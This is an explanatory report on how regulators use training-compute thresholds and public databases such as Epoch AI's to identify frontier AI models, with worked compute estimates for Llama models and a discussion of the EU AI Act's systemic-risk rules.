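# How regulators use public databases of AI models: training-compute thresholds and the tracking of frontier systems

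## Training compute, how it is estimated, and why laws refer to it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023, lawmakers have used it to identify the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and its competitors. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). A United States executive order of October 2023, since revoked, imposed reporting duties starting at 10^26 operations. Each figure is a compute threshold, a level of training compute at which a legal duty, presumption or control begins to apply.

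Developers seldom publish the training compute figures that laws with compute thresholds depend on. Regulators, legislators and analysts therefore turn to public databases of AI models, which list each model's developer, date, size and training compute. The compute figure sometimes comes from the developer but is often an estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs the main database. Whether such a database can support a law depends first on how accurately outsiders can estimate training compute.

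### What the number counts

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure, called an architecture. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next token, a short piece of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that an English token in its Llama 3 models averages just under four characters. After the long first run of training, called pre-training, developers refine the model in post-training, using smaller sets of chosen examples (fine-tuning) and often reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well.

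A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

Training compute is a total number of operations, whereas chip makers advertise speed, in operations per second, and people often confuse the two. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and co-authors at the Institute for Law and AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Over two weeks the total doubles, but the speed stays the same. Even a law firm's summary of the EU rules, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines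 for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", which cannot be compared with the EU threshold of 10^25 operations.

There is no agreement on which stages of training belong in the total. Pistillo and co-authors note that estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler argue for counting only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance measured only that stage, and because developers fine-tune the same model many times, so a regulator would have to remeasure compute for every version. They add that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that the highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. This last argument is based on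 the models of 2024 and holds only as long as post-training uses little compute relative to pre-training.

### Two ways to estimate it

An outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its database, explains where the six comes from. To process one token, the model uses each parameter roughly once, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens count once for each pass. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only those active parameters go into the formula.

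*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation and applies it to a table of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

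The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. In one of Epoch AI's examples, OpenAI disclosed that training a version of its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, and estimated the total at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

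Outsiders can look up utilisation less often than any of the other three inputs. In one analysis of what drives the growth of training compute, Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models. In an earlier guide to both methods, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggested assuming 30% for large language models, but were unsure of the best value. Because utilisation is often unknown, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods, which it calls "hardware-based" and "architecture-based", in the annex to its guidelines for model providers.

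### Llama 3.1 405B, worked both ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and, unusually, published what both formulas need. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware estimate, the model card from Meta gives 30.84 million hours of work by NVIDIA H100 chips. (The card's more prominent figure, 39.3 million, covers three models of different sizes.) Chip-hours already combine the number of chips with the time. If 16,384 chips ran throughout, the hours come to about 78 days. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilisation between 38% and 43%, depending on the stage. With 40%:

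30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware figure is about 16% higher. Part of the difference arises because the factor of six omits the operations that the model's attention mechanism uses to compare each token with others in the same passage, which do not depend on the number of parameters. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one 8,192-token passage through this model, about 9% more than six per parameter per token. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, that raises the total to 4.1 × 10^25. A later stage of pre-training used about 800 billion tokens in much longer passages. Meta describes it as following the main stage, so those tokens are probably additional to the 15.6 trillion, and they would add at least another 5%.

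The hardware figure is probably too high. Meta's utilisation numbers describe the chips while training was running properly, but training was often interrupted. In one 54-day period, Meta logged 466 interruptions, most of them unexpected and most of those caused by faulty hardware. Useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the 30.84 million hours include the stoppages, and the stoppages took up a tenth of the time, the figure drops to 4.0 × 10^25. The hours may also include post-training, since the model card gives only one total.

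| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| The same tokens, with NVIDIA's count per passage | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| The same, with a tenth of the hours lost | 4.0 × 10^25 |

With both corrections, the method that gave the higher estimate gives the lower one, so the gap between the methods is about the size of the errors in the inputs. Meta's published total, 3.8 × 10^25, matches the short formula to the last digit given. Meta very likely used that formula, so the match does not show which method is more accurate.

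Using the wrong input can change an estimate far more than the choice of method does. The NVIDIA datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the same number format. A footnote explains that this figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips part of the arithmetic, and that the ordinary speed is half as high. Someone who missed the footnote would get an estimate of 8.8 × 10^25, close to the American threshold of 10^26. With the correct peak speed, every plausible estimate for this model is well above the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the American one, so its legal status is the same whichever estimate is used. For a model estimated at 9 × 10^24, however, a discrepancy of 16% would be enough to put it over the European threshold.

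### Why lawmakers chose this measure

Developers know early how much compute they will use to train a model. Meta, for example, fixed a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, then trained a series of small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each and extrapolated to find the model size that would make the best use of the budget. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta went on to build. A developer in this position can tell a regulator months ahead that a model will cross a threshold. Nobody can test what a model can do until it exists, or count its users until it is released.

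Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. They assume an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they concede is low. Even at that rent, their estimates look too low, because 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation take about 7 million chip-hours, or nearly $13 million. The argument still holds at the higher cost, but it weakens as compute gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years.

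The third reason, which is the most important and the most open to dispute, is that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Researchers express this in scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments that relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Loss falls quite smoothly as compute rises. Meta used this relation to forecast Llama 3.1 405B's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. The forecast was only slightly too low.

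Practical skills improve less smoothly than loss as training compute grows. Pistillo and co-authors recount that early, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that scores then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts an almost correct answer as wrong. Regulators would have reason to worry either way, because a model can gain a dangerous skill that its smaller predecessors showed no sign of.

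Training compute also has practical advantages as a legal measure. A developer can change a model's score on a particular test without changing much else, but it can't reduce compute without weakening the model if the training method stays the same. A cloud company that rents out chips can also confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

Early advocates of compute thresholds treated compute as an initial filter, and none offered it as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but because each correlation is loose, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Hooker, in a 2024 critique that they answer, thought the proxy too poor to base regulation on. Under Heim and Koessler's proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator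 and test the model, and the test results should determine which safeguards it needs. The threshold alone should require only a few precautionary safeguards, which the developer could drop if the model proved harmless. Pistillo and co-authors likewise want "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a procedure for updating the threshold.

Other fields of law also use thresholds as a first filter. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. The number of users is easy to establish, and the threshold excludes thousands of small sites, though reaching it does not in itself make a platform harmful. If a filter for AI models lets through some harmless ones, later tests will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because it will not be examined again.

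### What a regulator can do with an inventory

The most obvious use of a public inventory is to identify the models that a rule covers. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 operations to train it. For the other models on their list, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, they relied on Epoch AI's estimates. Without those estimates, a regulator would have had to wait for companies to report the models themselves.

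When companies do come forward, the regulator can check their declarations against an inventory. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that, according to its own technical paper, has 300 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 2.7 × 10^25, so the regulator has good reason to ask how the developer reached its figure. In the Llama case, honest inputs from a single company produced a gap of 16%, which suggests that a difference of that size is not evidence of a false declaration, but that a factor of three needs an explanation. The check works only if the developer has disclosed something about the model's size, data or hardware.

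An agency also has to know how many models it will oversee, since it must read notifications and examine test results for each one. That number depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Pistillo and co-authors report that only two models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time they wrote. Officials can use a database with dates and compute figures to project such a trend before they set a threshold in law, and hire accordingly.

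An inventory of models shows when a threshold has gone out of date. According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 19 months, which is less time than many laws take to pass. Heim and Koessler classed models between 10^25 and 10^26 as frontier models in 2024. Two more years of the same growth would multiply the compute of the largest training runs by 19, leaving a threshold of 10^25 well below them. Llama 3.1 405B is still above the European threshold, but its rank on Epoch AI's capability index fell from third of 67 models at its release to 162nd of 240 by mid-2026.

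The inventory cannot settle whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. One reason to raise it is that cheaper chips bring more and more developers over a fixed threshold, and another is that experience may show that the models just above it are harmless. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Pistillo and co-authors cite research finding that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, so a model below the threshold today may be able to do what only a model above it could do a year or two ago.

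## Epoch AI's database: how a public inventory of models is built

The database now holds 3,731 models. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the page that defines the database's fields, 1,429 of them (38%) have a figure for training compute. For the rest, a regulator checking whether a model exceeds a threshold has to ask the developer or make an estimate.

Epoch AI first assembled the data for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues, and has added models ever since. The database includes models from as far back as 1950. Anyone may download, copy and republish the data if they credit the source.

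Epoch AI is a non-profit that became independent of its fiscal sponsor in early 2025. Epoch AI (2026) reports that it raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators that year, spent $5 million and had 21 full-time staff. Some of its paid work was for companies whose models it lists. OpenAI commissioned a mathematics benchmark, Google DeepMind a forecast of AI in 2030, and xAI an evaluation of Grok 4. Epoch AI publishes its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. The notes in its database records are probably a better safeguard than these disclosures, because a sceptic can use them to redo the calculations.

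### What the database includes

| Group | Rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Documented, able to learn, and actually trained | 3,731 |
| Notable | Meets at least one test of importance | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | Known or suspected to have used at least 10^23 FLOP | 521 |
| Frontier | Among the five largest by training compute at release | 138 |

Epoch AI's basic requirements for including a model are loose. According to its *Inclusion* page, the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first learning machines, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own. A theoretical work on the same kind of machine does not qualify, because it describes no trained model.

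Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it has a state-of-the-art result, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), more than a million monthly users, historical significance, many citations, or a high training cost. The training cost must exceed $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. The citation threshold is more than 5,000 on the criteria page but 1,000 on the main page of the database, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't explain the difference. Staff can also mark a model as notable at their discretion.

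Epoch AI has also changed its definition of a frontier model. In September 2025, according to its *Data on AI Models* (2025), the definition covered models that were among the ten largest when released, and it now covers the top five. Comparing counts of frontier models from different years therefore requires checking which definition each count used.

For a regulator, the notable group is the riskiest to rely on, because models are chosen for it more for their influence than for their size. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. This selection also distorts comparisons between countries. Chinese models have less often qualified as notable, so Epoch AI used the full database when it charted the growth of training compute in China.

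### How staff find a model

Epoch AI runs an automated Google search for new models every week, and staff add others from news coverage, company announcements, benchmarks and academic papers. It aims to list major models within two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018 and probably thinner in specialised fields such as audio generation.

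*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes a more thorough search for models above 10^23 FLOP. On Papers With Code, a website that collected machine-learning papers and test results, the researchers examined the best model on every benchmark with more than 100 entries, as well as every model with at least a billion parameters. On Hugging Face, a large repository of open-weight models, they examined models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. They found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might be. Searching the academic literature turned up no further models.

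Rahman and colleagues also searched in 15 languages other than English, entering three to six keywords in each and reading the first 100 results. For Chinese, they translated phrases such as "trillion parameter" with Google Translate and entered them in the Chinese search engine Baidu. This turned up many models they had not known about, and they checked two leaderboards of Chinese-language performance for more. Of the 81 confirmed models, 19 came from China. They then automated the foreign-language search to cover five languages a month, so each language is searched every three months.

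Chinese releases therefore get far more attention than an English-language search would give them, but no one finds a model until it has press coverage, a leaderboard score or public weights. The search for models above 10^25 FLOP covered developers less evenly. Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware, of which only ByteDance was Chinese. It looked briefly at the releases of other developers already in its database and used leaderboards to find the rest.

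Any search of this kind will miss some models. Rahman and colleagues mention commercial products in fields such as cybersecurity, whose makers rarely disclose technical details, and large models that a laboratory keeps secret. They did not know how many secret models there were. Coverage of smaller models may also get worse, since Epoch AI planned to concentrate on the leading developers in 2026.

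### One record: Llama 2 70B

Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023 and documented it unusually well, so Epoch AI uses it to explain the fields of a record. The entry gives the authors, the country, the date, the number of citations (16,911), the type and number of chips, the training time and the terms for downloading the model. Notes next to the figures explain where they came from.

For training compute, staff used both of the standard methods. Meta had reported 1,720,320 hours of work by NVIDIA A100 chips, and staff assumed 40% utilisation:

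1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The record gives 8.1 × 10^23, the average of the two. It also gives a utilisation of 41.9%, exactly the value at which the hardware formula yields 8.1 × 10^23. Staff therefore probably worked out the utilisation from the estimate, in which case it is not an independent check.

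Epoch AI's documentation is inconsistent about whether training compute includes fine-tuning. It defines the training compute field as pre-training plus fine-tuning, but its page on estimation puts fine-tuning in a separate column, which has a figure for only 260 models. The recitals of the AI Act include fine-tuning, so a European official cannot assume that a figure from the database covers the same compute as the Act.

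Each estimate also needs a confidence label. Since June 2024 these labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The estimate for Llama 2 70B is Confident. Estimates are usually Confident if staff had to assume only the utilisation, which varies little between large training runs. For MedBERT, a medical model, the developers reported using one chip for a week but not the number format, which could change the result by a factor of 4, so Epoch AI gives it as an example of a Likely estimate. If staff have to guess both the hardware and the training time, the estimate is normally Speculative.

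The label describes the most uncertain of three values (training compute, parameters and amount of data), counting only those that the record contains. Since 3,535 records have a label but only 1,429 have a compute figure, a large share of the labels cannot refer to compute.

### Estimating compute from test scores

If a developer publishes nothing about a model's size, data or hardware, staff can sometimes estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores, which tend to rise with compute. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. They then use each curve to find the compute that matches the model's score, and take the median of these estimates.

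To allow for improvements in training methods, staff fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This correction works for models of about the same age, but the method would still give figures that are too high for later ones.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the other models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method placed two models above the European threshold when their true compute was below it. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 to train, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24.

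Staff do not apply the method to reasoning models, because these do extra computation when they answer a question, which raises their scores without any additional training. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so staff compared the quality of their output. Meta had reported slightly under 10^25 operations for its video model Movie Gen. Users preferred the results of OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2, and both companies had ample hardware, so staff concluded that both models were probably over the threshold.

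### The models above 10^25 FLOP

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and that count has not changed since. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the count is more than a year out of date, although the database as a whole has kept growing. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above this level. If they have merely kept up that pace, about 30 more have appeared since the last update.

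Even for mid-2025, the number is uncertain. Epoch AI classes 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative, and it gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. None of the 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has a high-precision estimate. Filtering a spreadsheet for figures above 10^25 would miss the eight models without a figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

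Epoch AI's decision to list Inflection-2.5 relied on judgement. The developer, Inflection, said that training the model had taken 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, too low for the list. But the model outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 1.0 × 10^25. Staff therefore assumed that the newer model had used at least as much compute and listed it, although better data or training methods could also explain the improvement.

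Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it. For some, the estimated range extends past 10^25. For others, staff had too little information to make an estimate but suspected a large training run because of the model's ranking and the developer's resources.

The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI does not count new versions built on a model that is already above the threshold, so Llama 3.1 405B appears once, however many people have fine-tuned it. In its 2025 projections, Epoch AI likewise treated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because R1 is V3 with more post-training. The rule follows Epoch AI's expectation that the AI Act would require separate treatment for a fine-tuned version only if it significantly changed the risk.

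Applying the rule requires knowing which model a new release was built on, and closed developers often do not say. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 as separate entries because they were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which is also on the list. If both were built on GPT-4o itself, they should not count, and the total falls to 31.

### The supposed jump from 12 to 30

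In the spring of 2026, the number of models above the European threshold appeared to more than double within two weeks. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026), a post on the company's news blog, gave the number as 12 in April and credited a "Frontier Compute Report" by Epoch AI. On 2 May, the same blog published *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually* (2026), which put the number at more than 30 and warned companies that the earlier figure was out of date. Another post, *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026), repeated the higher number, citing an outlet called The Wire. Later in May, Tech Jack Solutions again gave the number as 12.

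The figure "more than 30" agrees with what Epoch AI had been reporting since June 2025. Twelve cannot be a correct count of the same thing, because the list is cumulative and already had 33 entries. It is unclear where the 12 came from. One guess is that someone counted developers instead of models, since the 33 models come from exactly 12 developers.

The blog is a poor source for Epoch AI's figures. Its post of 2 May states that training compute grew 44-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is 4.4-fold, and acknowledges that it has no working link to a source. There was no sudden jump, and the figure of 12 should be ignored.

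### Counting with uncertain estimates

A plain count treats every model on the list as certainly above the threshold and every other model as certainly below it. The confidence labels allow a better count, as the following calculation illustrates with invented models and percentages that do not come from Epoch AI.

Suppose an estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3 with 90% confidence, and the errors are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate. In a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so the standard deviation is 0.477 / 1.645 = 0.29.

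A model estimated at 2 × 10^25 is a factor of 2 above the threshold, which is 0.301 on the logarithmic scale, or 1.04 standard deviations. The chance that its true compute exceeds 10^25 is then about 85%. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 is only a third of a standard deviation below the threshold, and its chance of exceeding it is about 37%. The other labels bring the probabilities closer to even:

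| Estimate (FLOP) | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | 37% | 44% | 46% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 99% | 87% | 78% |

The expected number of models above the threshold is the sum of each model's probability of being above it. Suppose ten models are estimated at 2 × 10^25 and ten at 8 × 10^24, all accurate to within a factor of 3. A plain count gives 10, but the probabilities sum to 8.5 + 3.7, or about 12, because the models just below the threshold add 3.7 to the count and the uncertainty about those above it subtracts only 1.5. Similarly, if each of the 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out had a one-in-four chance of being over the threshold, five or six of them would belong on the list.

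The likely range around 12 depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, the true number will usually be between 9 and 16. But estimates from benchmark scores all rely on the same assumption about efficiency, and if that assumption is wrong, they are all wrong in the same direction. In the extreme case, where all twenty estimates are off by the same factor, there is a 15% chance that the true number is 0, a 48% chance that it is 10, and a 37% chance that it is 20. The average is still 12, but an agency that hired staff for 12 models would be overstaffed or understaffed in all three cases.

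Such probabilities are useful for planning, but they cannot establish whether a particular company has legal duties, because the law applies to the compute the company actually used. A 37% chance is a good reason to ask the developer for the figure.

### Official users, and the American threshold

In 2025 the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the UK's AI Security Institute paid Epoch AI for consultations, though it does not disclose the topics. An official of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology contributed to Epoch AI's 2025 projections of model counts. Epoch AI also lists the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency among the organisations that have cited its work.

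The AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical report on AI, commissioned analyses from Epoch AI in 2025. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani said his colleagues at the Index used Epoch AI's material extensively. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* tracks "notable" models by country and reports that training compute for these models doubles about every five months.

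Officials and the analysts they read clearly take Epoch AI seriously. However, most of these examples concern its research in general, and none shows an agency deciding a model's legal status based on a database entry.

Aggregator websites claim that the US government based its threshold of 10^26 operations on Epoch AI's data. The summary of Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* mentions "a direct impact on government policies" in the year of the executive order, but it names no policy. Epoch AI's writing about the order instead describes the order as influencing its work. Rahman and colleagues explained in April 2024 that the order and the AI Act had prompted them to start tracking models above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *All articles* page similarly presents its wider coverage of biology models as relevant to the order's separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

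The drafters cannot have taken 10^26 from a list of existing models either. The first model estimated to exceed it in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, more than a year after the order. The drafters may have extended a trend line, and Epoch AI's figures were one source for such a trend, but the claim that they used those figures is a guess unless someone involved in the drafting confirms it.

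## The European Union: 10^25 FLOP and the list of models with systemic risk

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. Companies with such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, which would provide an official inventory to compare with Epoch AI's. By early October 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published the list, although its AI Office had sent safety questions to about ten companies with advanced models.

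### How a model enters the class

A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to meet the first condition.

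In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says it expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as models improve. The compute threshold does not rise with it, so the presumption covers a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP both in 2023, when it would have been near the frontier, and in 2026, when it is far behind.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider, meaning the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate compute before they start training, the guidelines ask them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run. If these rules had applied when Meta set its compute budget for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta would have had to notify the Commission within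 two weeks, long before anyone outside the company could have tested the model. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it.

A provider whose planned training compute is below the threshold must keep counting compute after release, because the Commission treats all the provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, adds 1.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning in the spring and plans another 10^24 in the autumn. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, and the two-week notification period starts when the company knows it will go ahead with the autumn training.

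A provider can use the notification to argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the provider. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding the architecture, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will then consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case than one at 10^26, and its case gets better every year. Alternatively, the provider can argue that the model is among the most advanced but still poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept safety measures, such as filters against dangerous requests, as a reason for this, although the provider can count them towards its duties.

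The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Besides these individual exemptions, the Commission can deal with an ageing threshold by changing the number itself through a delegated act, which amends specified parts of a law without sending the whole law back through the legislature. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Those two developments would justify moving the threshold in opposite directions, so the wording gives little guidance. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, presented 10^25 as an initial value and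 put the number of companies with such models at "a handful". The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act, still has 10^25.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP. This matters most for models such as DeepSeek's, which combine strong capabilities with reported compute below the line. Annex XIII of the Act contains seven criteria for the decision, reproduced in part by Prighter's *Annex XIII* and in part by Springlex's *Annex XIII*. A public database can help with some of them:

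| Criterion | What a public database can supply |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Usually known for open-weight models, seldom for closed ones |
| Quality or size of the training data | Sometimes the size, hardly ever the quality |
| Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | A reported figure or an estimate |
| Types of input and output | Known for nearly all released models |
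| Benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools | Public test scores |
| Reach in the EU market | Nothing reliable |
| Number of registered end-users | Only what companies announce |

Reach is the clearest alternative to compute as a basis for designation. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Market impact is only one of seven criteria, so a popular model is not automatically classified as having systemic risk. But the Act allows designation for equivalent impact as well as equivalent capabilities, so the Commission could in principle designate a widely used model of middling ability. Only the provider knows how many registered business users it has in the EU.

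In its online answers about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), the European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated as a model with systemic risk, although neither is closely related to the size of the original training run.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Public compute estimates and test scores are an obvious place for experts outside the companies to look for models that deserve an alert, although Articles 51 and 52 don't require them to use any particular source.

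When the Commission designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria, the duties begin on the day it informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons. If a model crosses 10^25 FLOP and its provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can also designate it, but the duties then date back to the moment the model crossed the threshold, and the provider risks a fine for not notifying.

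### The lower line at 10^23

Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can pose systemic risk, but the definition of "general-purpose" sets no numerical threshold. The Commission's guidelines therefore add an indicator, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

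The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to the comparison of the draft and final versions in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the threshold to 10^23 because the draft's examples below that level were research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

In the final guidelines, the Commission justifies the 10^23 FLOP threshold by citing eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters, the size that the Act's recitals associate with generality. It estimated each model's training compute by applying the two standard formulas to details of the model, which in at least two cases came from published model cards. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is the clearest case of the Commission using public model data to set a threshold.

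The evidence is rather weak. One of the eight models is below the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Another, an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips, reaches 1.1 × 10^23 only because the Commission assumed 50% utilisation, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical. At 40%, the estimate falls to 8.6 × 10^22, which is also below the threshold. This matters little because the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. The definition excludes a model that only transcribes speech, even at 10^24 FLOP, and can include an unusually versatile model below 10^23.

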